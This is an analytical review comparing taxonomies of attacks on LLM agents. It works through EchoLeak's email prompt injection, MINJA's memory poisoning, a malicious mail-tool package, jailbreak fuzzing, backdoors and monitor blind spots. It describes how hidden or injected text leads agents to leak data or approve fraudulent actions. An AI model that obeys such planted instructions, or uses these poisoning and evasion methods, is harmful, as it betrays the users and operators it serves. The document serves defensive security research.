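Surveys put AutoDAN, a program that generates readable adversarial prompts, in different categories for another reason. Its inventors built it for jailbreaking, and Ferrag and colleagues classify it as a jailbreaking technique. Chhabra and colleagues list it among the strategies for indirect injection, because an attacker can also put the text it generates into outside content.

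The surveys also differ in how they classify attacks carried out with agents. Chu includes among the threats an early experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly known but unpatched software flaws. Chhabra's survey gives autonomous exploitation its own threat category, whereas Shahriar's puts research on it under applications. A security team worried about what attackers might do with agents needs such results in a list of threats, but they are of little use to a team that wants to protect its own agent.

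### Technique labels and the choice of defence

Defenders may not be able to work out what to do from a technique label. Chu's example was "adversarial inputs", which may refer to manipulated numbers or a poisoned document.

Indirect prompt injection, as Chhabra and colleagues describe it, also groups together attacks that need different defences. In some of these attacks, a program searches for a string of characters that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. The result is often gibberish, which a filter can detect by its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. In others, the attacker writes an ordinary sentence that looks like a legitimate instruction. A perplexity filter would not flag this sentence, so a limit on what the agent may do after reading a web page would be more useful. AutoDAN falls between the two because it optimises its text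 but keeps it readable.

Data poisoning covers an even wider range. The table shows four attacks that Ferrag and colleagues give this label.

| Attack | What the attacker corrupts | Where a defence could act |
|---|---|---|
| Medical misinformation (Alber and colleagues) | The text on which developers train the model | The choice of training data, or a check on the model's answers |
| PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) | Documents in a retrieval store | Control over who can add documents, and removal of bad ones |
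| Federated poisoning (Fang and colleagues) | The updates that separate devices send to a shared model | The step that combines the updates |
| MINJA | The agent's records of past work | Separate memories for each user, or checks before the software saves a record |

Deleting a poisoned document from a retrieval store stops the software from retrieving it, but deleting a false medical article from the training data doesn't change a model already trained on it. Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made harmful answers significantly more likely, while the model's scores on standard medical tests hardly changed. They proposed checking the model's answers against a structured database of medical knowledge, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That check wouldn't help much against MINJA, because the false answer can be another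 patient's real prescription.

A poisoned document can also be an optimised adversarial input. Zou and colleagues treated writing their poisoned texts as an optimisation problem, with one version for attackers who know the system's internals and another for those who don't. A defender might want to check the text itself as well as restrict who can add it to the store, but the label "poisoning" suggests only the restriction.

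The objection is much weaker for narrow labels. In a replay attack, the attacker captures a genuine request and sends it again. Ferrag's survey recommends giving each message a timestamp or a number that the receiver accepts only once, a remedy that follows directly from the attack's name. "Prompt injection" is far less specific, and the survey prescribes input sanitisation and strict validation for it under all four communication protocols it compares. Dividing attacks into finer techniques may therefore be part of the answer, as Ravia argued from the history of buffer overflows. Chu prefers to sort attacks by software layer instead.

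Some people use a taxonomy to find attacks for testing rather than to choose a defence, and a technique gives them something they can repeat and vary. GPTFuzz, for example, is a testing program that starts from known jailbreaks, generates variants and keeps those that work for the next round. According to Ferrag and colleagues, it reached success rates above 90% on several models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. Newer models have since replaced all of them, but testers can run the same procedure on the new ones.

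Schwartz and colleagues generated jailbreak prompts automatically and used them to train a detector called PromptGuard, whose accuracy on one test collection rose from 5.1% to 93.89%. Treating jailbreaks as one group, regardless of which part of an agent each one would reach, was an advantage here because training a detector requires examples of what it should detect.

Technique labels also let researchers compare results. Lupinacci and colleagues, whom Chhabra and colleagues cite, found that 94.4% of the agents they tested were vulnerable to prompt injection, 83.3% to backdoors in retrieved material, and 100% to attacks that exploited their trust in another agent. A tester could reasonably start with the last of these.

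Security companies describe their taxonomies similarly. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists red-teaming as one purpose of its categories. Cisco's *ai safety security taxonomy* pairs attack names with technique numbers from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue that also sorts attacks by technique. Both indicate how Cisco intends people to use the categories, but not whether people find more flaws by using them.

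Classifying by technique has limits even for testing and detection. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect injection with attacks adapted to each one, and every defence failed more than half the time. A detector that recognises known examples of a technique may miss a new version written to avoid it.

Results from testing an attack technique on a model may not hold for an agent built on that model. Shahriar and colleagues cite two studies in which agents were significantly easier to jailbreak than the models inside them. One of these, by Chiang and colleagues, linked the difference to three design choices: putting the goal directly into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), generating actions one step at a time, and feeding events from the environment back to the model. A builder can change all three without retraining the model. The label "jailbreak"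 doesn't identify these design choices, so a team that uses technique labels to find a weakness may still need a diagram of its own software to fix it.

### The three test cases by technique

| Case | Ferrag and colleagues | Chhabra and colleagues | Shahriar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Input manipulation, or system and privacy attacks | Prompt injection: indirect, deliberate, text-based | Injection |
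| MINJA | Model compromise, and again under protocol vulnerabilities | Direct prompt injection, by their rule about the attacker | Injection and poisoning |
| Postmark impostor | Protocol vulnerabilities | Tool abuse or protocol-level threats | No suitable class |

EchoLeak is the easiest to classify because all three surveys include indirect prompt injection. Its domain in the first column is uncertain because of how Ferrag and colleagues classify a very similar attack, Toxic Agent Flow. In that attack, an outsider posts a malicious issue in a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent reads the issue, fetches data from the user's private projects and publishes it. Ferrag and colleagues describe this attack under input manipulation but list it in their table of system and privacy attacks. Someone who remembered EchoLeak as a data leak might look for it there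 too.

Chhabra and colleagues call an injection direct when the attacker is the end user, and indirect when the attacker owns or supplies the outside information. By this rule MINJA is a direct injection, because its attacker is an end user. But its victim is another end user, to whom the attack looks much more like an indirect injection. The rule is therefore ambiguous when an agent has several users, though it works well when there is only one.

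The Postmark impostor comes closest to what Ferrag and colleagues call supply chain and metadata poisoning. That label is correct, but the attack could have passed both controls they recommend for it, code signing and integrity monitoring. A signature proves who released a piece of code, so it might have revealed that the package didn't come from Postmark. It wouldn't have exposed the extra line, because the developer who added the line also released the package. Integrity monitoring would have detected that version 1.0.16 differed from the previous version, which is normal for a new release.

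## Classifying by where the harmful input comes from

Some surveys classify threats by origin instead of technique. A technique label such as "prompt injection" doesn't identify who wrote the harmful text or how it reached the model. "Origin" can mean the channel by which the input arrives, the attacker's position, or the cause of the failure in the model, and confusing these meanings can lead a survey to misclassify an attack.

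### Channel, position and cause

The channel is the route by which harmful input reaches the agent, such as the user's request, a retrieved document, a stored record or a tool's description. The attacker's position is the access they have, which may be only the ability to send someone an email. The cause is the weakness that lets the input cause harm, such as the model's inability to separate instructions from data.

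The channel, the attacker and the cause can vary independently. If an innocent user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the channel is the user's prompt but the attacker is an outsider. Coding models sometimes invent names for software packages. In package hallucination, an attack that Kim and colleagues describe, an attacker registers a malicious package under a name that models often invent. The channel is the package, the attacker has never contacted the agent, and the cause is a mistake that the model would have made anyway.

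| Case | Channel | Attacker's position | Cause in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot retrieves | Outsider who can send email | It treats text in the email as instructions |
| MINJA | The attacker's questions, then stored records | Ordinary user | It imitates past work without checking it |
| Postmark impostor | The tool's code | Developer of the tool | None |

A builder needs to know the channel the harmful input comes through to decide where to put a filter, and the attacker's position to judge who could carry out the attack. Knowing the cause of the vulnerability helps the builder decide whether to retrain the model or change the software around it.

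### A grid of source and effect

Gan and colleagues argue that component-based schemes misplace threats that span several components. They propose a grid that classifies threats by source and effect.

They base their reasoning about sources on how a language model works. A model with parameters θ assigns each possible output y a probability, p_θ(y | x), that depends only on θ and the input x. A bad output must therefore come from the input, the model or both.

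| Source | What it means | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The attacker can't modify the model but can design its inputs | Adversarial examples, goal hijacking, prompt leakage, model extraction, jailbreaks |
| Model | The inputs are harmless and the model is defective | Hallucination, memorisation of training data, bias |
| Both | The attacker designs inputs to exploit weaknesses in the model | Backdoors, privacy leakage |

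The effect is classed as security or safety if the output is wrong, including when it doesn't meet the developer's or user's needs. It is classed as privacy if private information leaks, and as ethics if the output isn't "incorrect" but raises a concern such as unfairness. An adversarial example, an input with small changes that make the model misjudge it, belongs under inputs and security. Prompt leakage belongs under inputs and privacy, and bias under model and ethics.

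The rows are harder to separate than the reasoning suggests. Every output depends on both the input and the model, so "both" could cover almost everything. Gan and colleagues list jailbreaking under inputs, but they define it as exploiting a model's vulnerabilities and attribute it mainly to insufficient safety training, which sounds like a combined threat. They also include jailbreaks that alter the model's settings, although the inputs row is for attackers who can't modify the model.

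Classifying threats by what the attacker changed would be clearer. Ordinary jailbreaks would stay under inputs and backdoors under both. But extracting training data, which Gan and colleagues count as privacy leakage, would move to inputs, because an attacker can do it by prompting an unmodified model.

A more serious problem for builders is that the grid doesn't account for how much each source should be trusted. Gan and colleagues note that goal hijacking may start from a user's input or an external database, and they treat these alike because both are inputs to the model. But an agent should usually obey its user's instruction to cancel an order, and it should not obey the same instruction from a web page.

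Agent developers already act on this difference. Kim and colleagues examined three open-source coding agents and three open-source web agents. The coding agents, which normally work in folders that the user trusts, mostly restricted actions instead of filtering inputs. The web agents, which read pages written by strangers, did filter inputs, though usually with incomplete lists and rules. Some of the defences that Gan and colleagues describe also assume that some inputs deserve more trust than others. One marks text to show the model where it came from, and another trains the model to prioritise privileged instructions.

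Gan and colleagues' grid leaves out where the harmful input comes from, and the tags in their table of key papers don't reliably show it either. The table tags each paper with features of agents, including memory and inputs from several sources. Greshake and colleagues' work on indirect injection has the tag for several sources. But a paper by Pasquini and colleagues, which the text cites for hijacking an agent through a contaminated database, is tagged only for the language model itself.

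They could also reply that the model receives all its input as a single text, so a hijack works in much the same way wherever the text came from. This is a good reason for someone training a model to study these attacks together, but it doesn't help a builder decide which sources the agent may take instructions from.

### Adversaries, vectors and risks

Kim and colleagues distinguish three adversaries by the access each has to the agent during the attack, and assign six attack vectors to them.

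| Adversary | Access | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| External | Can't interact with the agent directly, but can change things it may retrieve | V1 indirect prompt injection; V2 malicious data injection; V3 tool poisoning and manipulation |
| User-level | Can put harmful content into the agent's input | V4 direct prompt injection |
| Internal | Can reach components inside the agent | V5 model poisoning; V6 memory poisoning |

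V2 covers harmful material that contains no instruction, such as a malicious package or a false value in a payment. V4 includes cases where an attacker controls only part of an innocent user's input. Kim and colleagues describe the external adversary as the most constrained but highly realistic, and the internal adversary as the most severe but less practical.

They then list seven risks:

- R1: many different untrusted interfaces, such as outside data, memory and other companies' tools
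- R2: following the wrong instructions
- R3: unconstrained or unsafe data flow
- R4: hallucinations and other mistakes by the model
- R5: leakage of private data
- R6: unauthorised or unintended actions, and corruption of data
- R7: exhaustion of resources and denial of service

R1 covers the untrusted interfaces through which harmful input reaches the model. R2 to R4 cover the weaknesses in or around the model that let the input take effect, and R5 to R7 cover the resulting damage. These are stages of an attack, and one attack will normally involve several of them.

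A flaw in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, illustrates the difference between R2 and R3. AutoGPT passed text from web pages straight to the user's terminal, including hidden codes that control what a terminal displays. An attacker could use those codes to conceal a command or trick the user into approving one. This was unsafe data flow because the model did not follow any instructions from the page.

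That flaw was one of five in AutoGPT that Kim and colleagues traced through their risks. They found that the repairs mostly limited the damage. For example, after one repair the agent could no longer overwrite an important configuration file, but a web page could still cause the model to try. In three of the five cases, the repairs did not change the model's tendency to follow injected instructions.

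Kim and colleagues consider this a gap and recommend filtering inputs and tracking untrusted data. David C, who prefers hard limits on what the system can do, would probably be less critical of the repairs. In either view, listing the model's failure separately from its consequence helps a builder see which one a repair addresses.

### From design choices to risks

The same survey connects the risks to seven choices in an agent's design. Each choice falls on a continuous scale of flexibility, and more flexibility generally means more risk. The last column of the table applies these scales to EchoLeak.

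| Design dimension | Least to most flexible | Risks it affects | In EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No outside data to any outside data | R1 | Anyone could email the employee |
| Memory | None to memory that lasts across sessions | R1 | Not needed |
| Tools | None to arbitrary tools | R1 | Search of mail and files |
| Workflow | Simple chat to steps the model plans itself | R2, R3, R4 | Search, then answer |
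| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data to any sensitive data | Severity of R5, R6, R7 | Mailbox and internal documents |
| Action | Replies only to changing things outside | Severity of R5, R6, R7 | Replies and retrieval |
| User interface | Plain text to interactive pages | Severity of R5, R6, R7 | Images loaded automatically |

In Kim and colleagues' analysis of EchoLeak, the email entered through an untrusted interface (R1), data flowed without restriction through the retrieval process (R3), and private information reached the attacker's server (R5). They leave out R2, which seems to belong there as well, since according to Ravia the model followed instructions in the email. The omission affects the choice of defence because, in their own list, training a model to keep to its original instructions addresses R2, while tracking data from untrusted sources addresses R3.

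The design dimensions, unlike the list of risks, explain which features of Copilot made the attack possible. The attack needed an agent that read strangers' messages, had access to confidential files and displayed its answers in a program that fetched images. It didn't need an agent with much freedom to act, since Copilot could not send email. A plain-text display would have stopped data from leaking this way, even if the model still followed the email's instructions.

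The evidence for these connections consists of reasoning and examples rather than measurements, so the scales can't be used to calculate how much risk an extra tool adds. Kim and colleagues also warn that the dimensions are independent in concept but may depend on each other in practice. For instance, connecting an agent to a mailbox gives it both untrusted input and sensitive data.

### Memory poisoning by an ordinary user

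MINJA, the memory case, does not fit the category Kim and colleagues put it in. They define V6 as an attack by someone who can directly manipulate the agent's memory, and they cite Dong and colleagues' paper introducing MINJA as an example. But the attacker in MINJA is an ordinary user without that access.

This matters because the adversary's position indicates how practical an attack is. Any registered user of a shared agent might be able to poison its memory store, but a company that read "internal adversary" might conclude it was safe as long as no intruder could reach the store.

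Kim and colleagues could reply that they classify by access when the attack is carried out, not when the attacker prepares it. If planting the records is only preparation, the attack takes place later, when the victim's question retrieves them. By then the harmful content is inside the agent, but the only person using the agent is the victim. The attacker may have logged out weeks earlier.

Kim and colleagues also assign backdoors to the internal adversary, but no single reading of the rule puts both backdoors and MINJA there. An attacker needs access to the model to plant a backdoor, but may later need only to get the trigger into something the agent reads. If planting counts as part of the attack, a backdoor requires internal access, while MINJA requires only a user's access. If planting doesn't count, neither attack clearly requires internal access.

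A better reply would be that V6 names the component under attack, and that other attacks in the group do assume control over the memory or knowledge base. This grouping is reasonable, but it classifies attacks by the part of the agent they target rather than by the attacker's position. MINJA could instead have two labels, user-level adversary for how it starts and memory poisoning for what it does next.

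The risks can describe this sequence, but not in the order that Kim and colleagues list them. The attacker's questions first cause the software to store corrupted records, which is a consequence (R6). The memory then becomes an untrusted interface (R1) for the next user. The model imitates a bad record and returns the wrong patient's prescription, which is R6 again and may also be R5. The attack therefore goes through the stages twice, and the damage from the first pass makes the second possible.

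### Inherent flaws, outside attacks and interactions

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, complain that existing taxonomies list what happens without explaining why it keeps happening. They call Gan and colleagues' grid innovative but "still macro", meaning too coarse. Their own scheme has three origins:

- Endogenous threats come from flaws in the agent itself, such as weak reasoning or losing track of a long task.
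- Exogenous threats are attacks by outside adversaries, and run in one direction. They include prompt injection, jailbreaks, adversarial examples, and backdoors and poisoning.
- Interaction threats come from feedback between the agent and its surroundings, including tools and other agents.

Beneath these, Xu and colleagues identify six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| P1. Instruction boundary collapse | The model mistakes outside content for an instruction |
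| P2. State persistence and integrity hazards | The software keeps corrupted records and later supplies them as trusted context |
| P3. Authority amplification via tools | A small error in the model's text becomes an action with the user's privileges |
| P4. Untrusted observations and feedback integrity | The agent doesn't check that what it observes is genuine |
| P5. Long-horizon composition and error amplification | Small errors accumulate over many steps |
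| P6. Multi-agent emergence and responsibility diffusion | A group of agents does harm that no one agent's behaviour explains |

Arithmetic shows why P5 matters. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Xu and colleagues argue that the errors are not independent, because an early mistake changes the information the agent uses for later decisions, making further mistakes more likely.

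To classify a new threat, they first identify its mechanism and then its origin. Each family of threats has one primary mechanism and up to two others that make it worse. For indirect prompt injection, the primary mechanism is P1, and P4 makes it worse. They expect this scheme to last because particular attacks change faster than the design weaknesses behind them.

The three origins do not separate attacks reliably. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that puts a deceptive pop-up window on the screen of an agent that works from images, and its average success rate in tests was 86%. Xu and colleagues discuss this attack under all three origins, as a failure of the agent's perception (endogenous), an adversarial example (exogenous), and abnormal perception of the environment (an interaction threat).

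In the pop-up attack, as in most others, an adversary exploits a weakness in the agent, and the exploit takes place in the environment. The three origins therefore describe aspects of an attack and can't serve as alternative categories.

Classifying the pop-up attack by mechanism gives a more consistent result. All three families that include the attack have P4 as their primary mechanism, so someone who started with the mechanism would get the same answer whichever origin they chose. This is only one example, but it suggests that the first step of the procedure is more useful than the second.

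Exogenous attacks also may not all run in one direction. Xu and colleagues include multi-round jailbreaks among them, and in some of these the attacker adjusts each message to the agent's last reply. This creates a feedback loop, which is supposed to distinguish interaction threats. Agent Smith, the jailbreak that spreads between agents, is listed as both an exogenous attack and an interaction threat.

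### The three test cases by origin

| Case | Gan and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Inputs; privacy | External adversary, V1 | Exogenous, P1 |
| MINJA | Inputs or both; security, perhaps privacy | Listed as internal, V6; user-level by access | Exogenous, P2 |
| Postmark impostor | No suitable source; privacy | External adversary, V3 | Interaction, loosely; P3 at best |

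EchoLeak is easy to classify by source, because an outsider's text entered through an ordinary channel and the model acted on it. Its effect is harder to place in the grid. Gan and colleagues would call the leak a privacy issue, but the model also did something its user didn't want, which meets their definition of a security issue.

MINJA could go in two of the survey's categories. The survey discusses contaminated databases under goal hijacking, which comes from the inputs, but it discusses poisoned memory and poisoned knowledge bases under backdoors, which come from both the inputs and the model. It defines a backdoor as entering during training, and MINJA doesn't involve retraining the model. A poisoned record does resemble a backdoor in practice, since it stays hidden until the right question retrieves it, but the resemblance is in how the attack behaves and not in where it comes from.

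Xu and colleagues classify MINJA more easily, as exogenous poisoning that works through persistent state. They record the attacker's knowledge separately, listing MINJA as a black-box attack, in which the attacker can't see the system's internals, and AgentPoison, an earlier attack on memory, as white-box. According to their summary, AgentPoison succeeded more than 80% of the time on average after poisoning only 0.1% of the store. Separating the attacker's knowledge from the attack's origin avoids treating every memory attacker as an insider. However, "exogenous" covers both a stranger who sends an email and a registered user who asks questions, and a company would control their access in different ways.

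The Postmark impostor exposes a limit in the reasoning behind the grid. The user's request was harmless, the model had no relevant flaw, and its output, a request to send an email, was correct. The harm began after the output, so the grid can miss it even if every bad output comes from the input or the model. Gan and colleagues include external tools in their model of an agent and claim that the grid covers existing threats comprehensively, so leaving dishonest tools to ordinary software security would be hard to justify.

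Kim and colleagues have the best category for the Postmark impostor, because V3 explicitly includes harmful code in a tool's implementation. V2 overlaps somewhat, since its examples include malicious packages and the impostor was distributed as a package. Their mapping of vectors to risks also has a gap. They list indirect injection, data injection and memory poisoning as routes to private data leakage, but not tool poisoning, which they connect with unauthorised actions. Secretly copying an email is both an unauthorised action and a leak. They may not have meant the list to be complete, but a tester who relied on it might never check whether a tool was leaking data.

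Describing the external adversary as the most constrained is also misleading in this case. The package's developer could only publish it and wait for someone to install it, but after that his code handled every message the agent sent through the tool.

Xu and colleagues' scheme would probably place the impostor under tool-calling failures, a family of interaction threats, because that is where they discuss MCP servers. Yet the theft was a one-way attack by an outsider, with no feedback loop. That fits their definition of an exogenous threat, but none of the exogenous families covers tools. The closest mechanism is P3, since the tool had authority to send mail, but P3 describes an agent that misuses its authority, and this agent did what its user asked. Xu and colleagues also warn that someone can manipulate an agent into misusing a tool whose code is safe, whereas the agent in the Postmark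 case correctly used a tool whose code was unsafe.

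## Classifying by layer, by time and by several dimensions at once

Most of the schemes described so far leave out time, although in MINJA weeks may pass between the attacker's questions and the harm to the victim. Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model (April 2026) divides an agent into seven layers and adds a separate scale for how long an attack takes to work. Baek and colleagues followed in September with a scheme that gives each threat four kinds of label. Both schemes capture more of an attack than a single list of categories can, but neither is easy to apply consistently. Chu also draws a stronger conclusion from the layers than they support.

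### Seven layers

Chu wants builders to be able to tell from an attack's category where to put a defence, so each layer has its own trust boundary and controls. The last column of the table paraphrases the tests Chu used to assign papers to layers.

| Layer | What the software takes on trust | An attack belongs here if it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation | The trained model | Works on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training |
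| L2 Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning | Needs access to that reasoning while the agent runs |
| L3 Memory | The records it retrieves | Writes something that takes effect at a later reading |
| L4 Tool execution | The results of tools | Arrives in a tool's result or affects a tool call |
| L5 Coordination | Messages from other agents | Needs at least two communicating agents |
| L6 Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | Is in place before the agent starts |
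| L7 Governance | Logs, as a true record of the agent's intent | Concerns accountability or oversight |

Two parts of an agent count as separate layers if they meet two conditions. First, their trust boundaries must be independent, so that an attack on one isn't visible at the other without extra monitoring. Second, they must need different defences, so that a control that works at one layer is useless at the other. Memory and tools count as separate, for example, because a program that checks the format of tool results can't inspect embeddings, the lists of numbers the software uses to search its memory.

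The first two layers are the hardest to separate because the same model performs the functions of both. Chu distinguishes them by what the attacker manipulates, which is the trained weights in L1 and the current plan and reasoning in L2. A layer therefore identifies where controls apply and need not be a separate piece of software.

Chu's own list of defences doesn't fully meet the second condition, because five of its fifteen classes protect two layers each. For example, filtering covers L1 and L4, and human review covers L4 and L7. Chu could reply that a filter on the user's input and a filter on tool results are two controls with the same name. This is harder to argue for human review, because a person who approves a payment checks the tool call and provides accountability in a single act.

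Governance also overlaps with everything else. Chu counts any attack that nobody can trace as a failure at L7, whichever layer it started in.

At the tool layer, Chu attributes every documented attack to one cause, "principal trust inversion". An agent should give most weight to its developer, then to the company that operates it, then to the user, and least to its surroundings. In practice, agents often treat a tool's result as authoritative even when a stranger wrote the content. This describes EchoLeak well and suggests marking every tool result with its level of trust as a remedy. But it doesn't explain every attack Chu places at this layer. In one experiment, a GPT-4 agent exploited known software flaws as the attacker's instrument, without anyone having deceived it.

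Chu compares the model with ten earlier works and concludes that none combines architectural layers with time classes and formal claims. The comparison is unreliable about layers. Chu credits *AI Agents Under Threat* with no layers and writes that surveys of its kind do not map threats to components, but Deng and colleagues built that survey's tree from components and recorded one for each paper in their table. Chu's reference list also gives the survey's first author as Wang instead of Deng. Parts of a tree may not be layers, but Chu credits Kim and colleagues with three layers for a division into data, model and system. Chu also credits a 2025 survey of trustworthy agents by Yu and colleagues with no layers. Given the mistake about Deng and colleagues, that count needs checking against Yu and colleagues' own categories.

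### Four time classes

The second scale measures the time between planting an attack and the harm it causes. A session is one continuous period of use, such as a single conversation.

| Class | Gap between planting and harm | What a defender would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Instantaneous | None, as both happen in one call to the model | The current input and output |
| T2 Session-persistent | Ends within the session | The whole session |
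| T3 Cross-session | Spans at least one break between sessions | What enters and leaves memory over many sessions |
| T4a Drift | Nothing is planted, and behaviour shifts gradually | Behaviour over hundreds of sessions |
| T4b Dormant | Lasts until a trigger appears, which may be never | Nothing unusual happens before the trigger |

The last column is the most useful part of the scheme. A monitor that discards its data at the end of each conversation can't connect a record planted in March with a wrong answer in April, however good it is at judging single conversations. Chu also separates drift from dormant attacks because long-term monitoring may reveal drift, but a backdoor in the weights leaves no trace in behaviour until it activates. To find the backdoor before then, a defender would have to examine the model itself.

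The time scale and the layers are not fully independent, although Chu calls them "orthogonal". The coding rules assign a paper to T3 only if the attack writes to memory, which ties T3 to L3. A T4b attack must be in the weights or the training data, which ties T4b to L1. Some cells of the grid are nearly empty partly because of these definitions.

The rules are also hard to follow. One of Chu's worked examples is a study of sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Chu places it partly in T3 because the weights persist from one session to the next, although the attack writes nothing to memory.

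| Case | Layer | Time class | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | L4 | T1 or T2 | Also passes the test for L3 |
| MINJA | L3 | T3 | Well |
| Postmark impostor | L6 | T2 | The layer fits, the time class doesn't |

EchoLeak's classification in the table is based on Chu's entry for indirect injection through web pages, files and email. The outsider's text arrived in a search result, which makes it L4. But the email also sat in a mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, and Chu's test for L3 is whether something written earlier takes effect when the agent reads it later. The time class depends on when the gap begins. The attack is almost instantaneous if the gap begins when the email enters the prompt, but the gap may span several sessions if it begins when the email reaches the mailbox. Even then, T3 doesn't apply, because the agent never wrote the email to its memory.

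Chu classifies MINJA as L3 and T3, and it clearly fits both. For such attacks, Chu recommends restricting who can write to memory, among other controls. That restriction would not be enough against MINJA, because the agent's own software writes the record. Keeping each user's memories separate, which Chu also recommends, would help more.

The Postmark impostor fits L6 because the malicious code was in place before the agent started. For the same reason, it doesn't fit T2, which requires the planting and the harm to happen in one session. The extra line of code copied every email in every session until someone removed the package. T3 and T4 don't fit either, because the code was neither a memory record nor a change to the model's weights. Chu may have assigned T2 because an agent reloads its tools in each session.

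Chu also describes the Postmark attack as working through instructions in a tool's description, but the harmful line was in the code. The main control Chu proposes is for the software to compare a digital fingerprint of each tool with an approved list before the agent starts. This would have stopped an automatic update but, like integrity monitoring, it wouldn't have warned a user who approved the new version.

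### Can a defence at one layer detect an attack at another?

Chu's most ambitious claim is that a defence at one layer has "zero detection power" against an attack at another. The claim concerns a "pure" defence, which reads the data of only one layer, and an attack confined to a different layer. If Xᵢ is the data at layer i, where the defence is, and the attack is at layer j, the proof has three steps:

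1. Whether the defence raises an alarm depends only on Xᵢ.
2. The attack is confined to layer j, so the probability distribution of Xᵢ is the same with the attack as without it.
3. The probability of an alarm is therefore also the same:

Pr(alarm | attack) = Pr(alarm | no attack)

A filter with zero detection power can still raise alarms. If it flags 2% of harmless inputs, it will also flag 2% of inputs during the attack, so an alarm gives the defender no information.

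Step 2 is the weak point. In the main text, Chu derives it from the claim that no data belongs to two layers at once, but it doesn't follow from that claim. A letter and its French translation may share no sentences, but anyone who reads the translation learns what is in the letter. Similarly, a poisoned record can change the agent's plan and its tool calls even if the record never leaves the memory store.

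The appendix repairs the proof by defining a confined attack as one that leaves the distribution of data at every other layer unchanged. The result is then valid, but the proof no longer uses disjointness and relies only on the fact that an alarm can't respond to an attack that doesn't affect the alarm's input.

It's also doubtful that the layers are disjoint. Chu defines the data of L1 as the model's weights, but elsewhere assigns a perplexity filter to L1 because the filter reads sequences of tokens. Tool results, retrieved records and plans all become tokens in the prompt. If tokens belong to L1, L1 overlaps with most of the other layers.

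Chu gives an example of an attack that passes through several layers. A customer sends a support agent a PDF with an instruction in tiny text to remember that a certain customer's large refunds need no checking. The agent reads the PDF through a tool and saves the instruction in its long-term memory. Six weeks later it retrieves that record while handling another request and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The instruction appeared in a tool result, a memory record and the prompt from which the agent planned its action. Chu concedes that the memory and tool layers are "not orthogonal" here. The appendix excludes from the theorem any attack that spans layers, although Chu regards such chains as especially dangerous.

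Attacks on agents are rarely confined to one layer, because most do harm by changing what the agent does. In the medical version of MINJA, for example, an attack that enters through memory makes the agent look up the wrong patient. A control on tool calls could detect this by comparing the patient in the database query with the one in the user's request.

The Postmark impostor comes much closer to satisfying the theorem, because nothing the agent read or wrote was unusual. Someone had to inspect the code or the outgoing traffic to detect the extra copy.

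The other premise is that the defence reads only one layer. Chu considers this realistic for most deployed defences, but builders can avoid this limit fairly easily. The agent's software already combines the user's request, tool results and memory records into one prompt, so a program that scans the prompt reads material from several layers. Chu also proposes a log that would record which memory entries and tool results the agent used at each step and who authorised the action. A monitor that used this log would also read information from more than one layer.

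A weaker version of the principle still holds. Before relying on a control, a builder should ask what data it reads, when it reads them and whether the attack would change them. In the refund example, a monitor of the first session would have access to the hidden text but not the refund, and a monitor of the second would have access to the suspicious record but not its source. Either might still prevent the fraud. This is a good reason to place several controls at different points, but it doesn't support Chu's further conclusion that an attacker will simply choose whichever layer is undefended. An attacker may not be able to reach that layer. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker could send an email but couldn't alter the model's weights.

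### Four kinds of label for one threat

Baek and colleagues do not look for one correct place for each attack. They write a threat as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

where each letter stands for a set of labels.

| Dimension | What it records | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| S, affected surface | What the attack affects | Goal and state; reasoning and planning; memory and knowledge; action and tools; policy and logic; infrastructure; supply chain; governance and oversight |
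| B, boundary | Where information or authority crosses between parties | Human–agent; agent–agent; agent–tool or service; agent–environment; infrastructure, supply-chain and governance interfaces |
| P, security property | What the attack violates | Integrity of goals, of state and knowledge, of actions and authorisation, or of interaction and trust; oversight and accountability; confidentiality; availability; physical safety |
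| A, architecture | The kind of system in which researchers have tested it | Single agent; hierarchy; pipeline; collaborating peers; changing network; several agents in an unclear arrangement |

The first three dimensions describe the threat, and the fourth describes the evidence about it. If a threat lacks the hierarchy label, researchers in the selected studies haven't tested it in a hierarchy, but a hierarchy could still be vulnerable to it.

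Classifying attacks by several dimensions can distinguish those that look alike on one. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments in which the harm crosses the same boundary, between agents. In one, an attacker alters messages so that the agents give wrong answers, which violates the integrity of goals and trust. In the other, one agent extracts personal data that had been given only to another agent, which violates confidentiality.

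A full entry for EchoLeak, on the model of the entries that Baek and colleagues give for these experiments, might look like this:

| Dimension | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Affected surface | Reasoning and planning; memory and knowledge | The model followed the email's instructions and disclosed internal documents it had retrieved |
| Boundary | Agent–tool; human–agent | The email came in through a search, and the data went out through the answer shown to the employee |
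| Security property | Goal integrity; interaction and trust integrity; confidentiality | Copilot served the outsider's aim, treated a stranger's text as an instruction and leaked data |
| Architecture | Single agent | Ravia's group demonstrated the attack on one assistant |

This is a better description than "indirect prompt injection" because it includes the leak as well as the way in, but it leaves out the order of events. If a dishonest employee persuaded an assistant to ignore its developer's rules and send internal documents to an outside service, the attack would be classified identically, because it affects the same surfaces, crosses the same boundaries and violates the same properties. But the employee's attack enters through the user and leaves through a tool, while EchoLeak enters through a tool and leaves through the user's screen, so filtering retrieved emails would help against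 EchoLeak but not against the employee.

Baek and colleagues state that their labels don't record order or cause. An entry for EchoLeak therefore can't show that the misplaced trust in the email led to the leak, or which safeguards failed in between. Their main table also summarises families of threats instead of single attacks. The family that contains prompt injection has three boundaries, two properties and two architectures. That makes 12 combinations, and the table doesn't show which ones anyone has tested.

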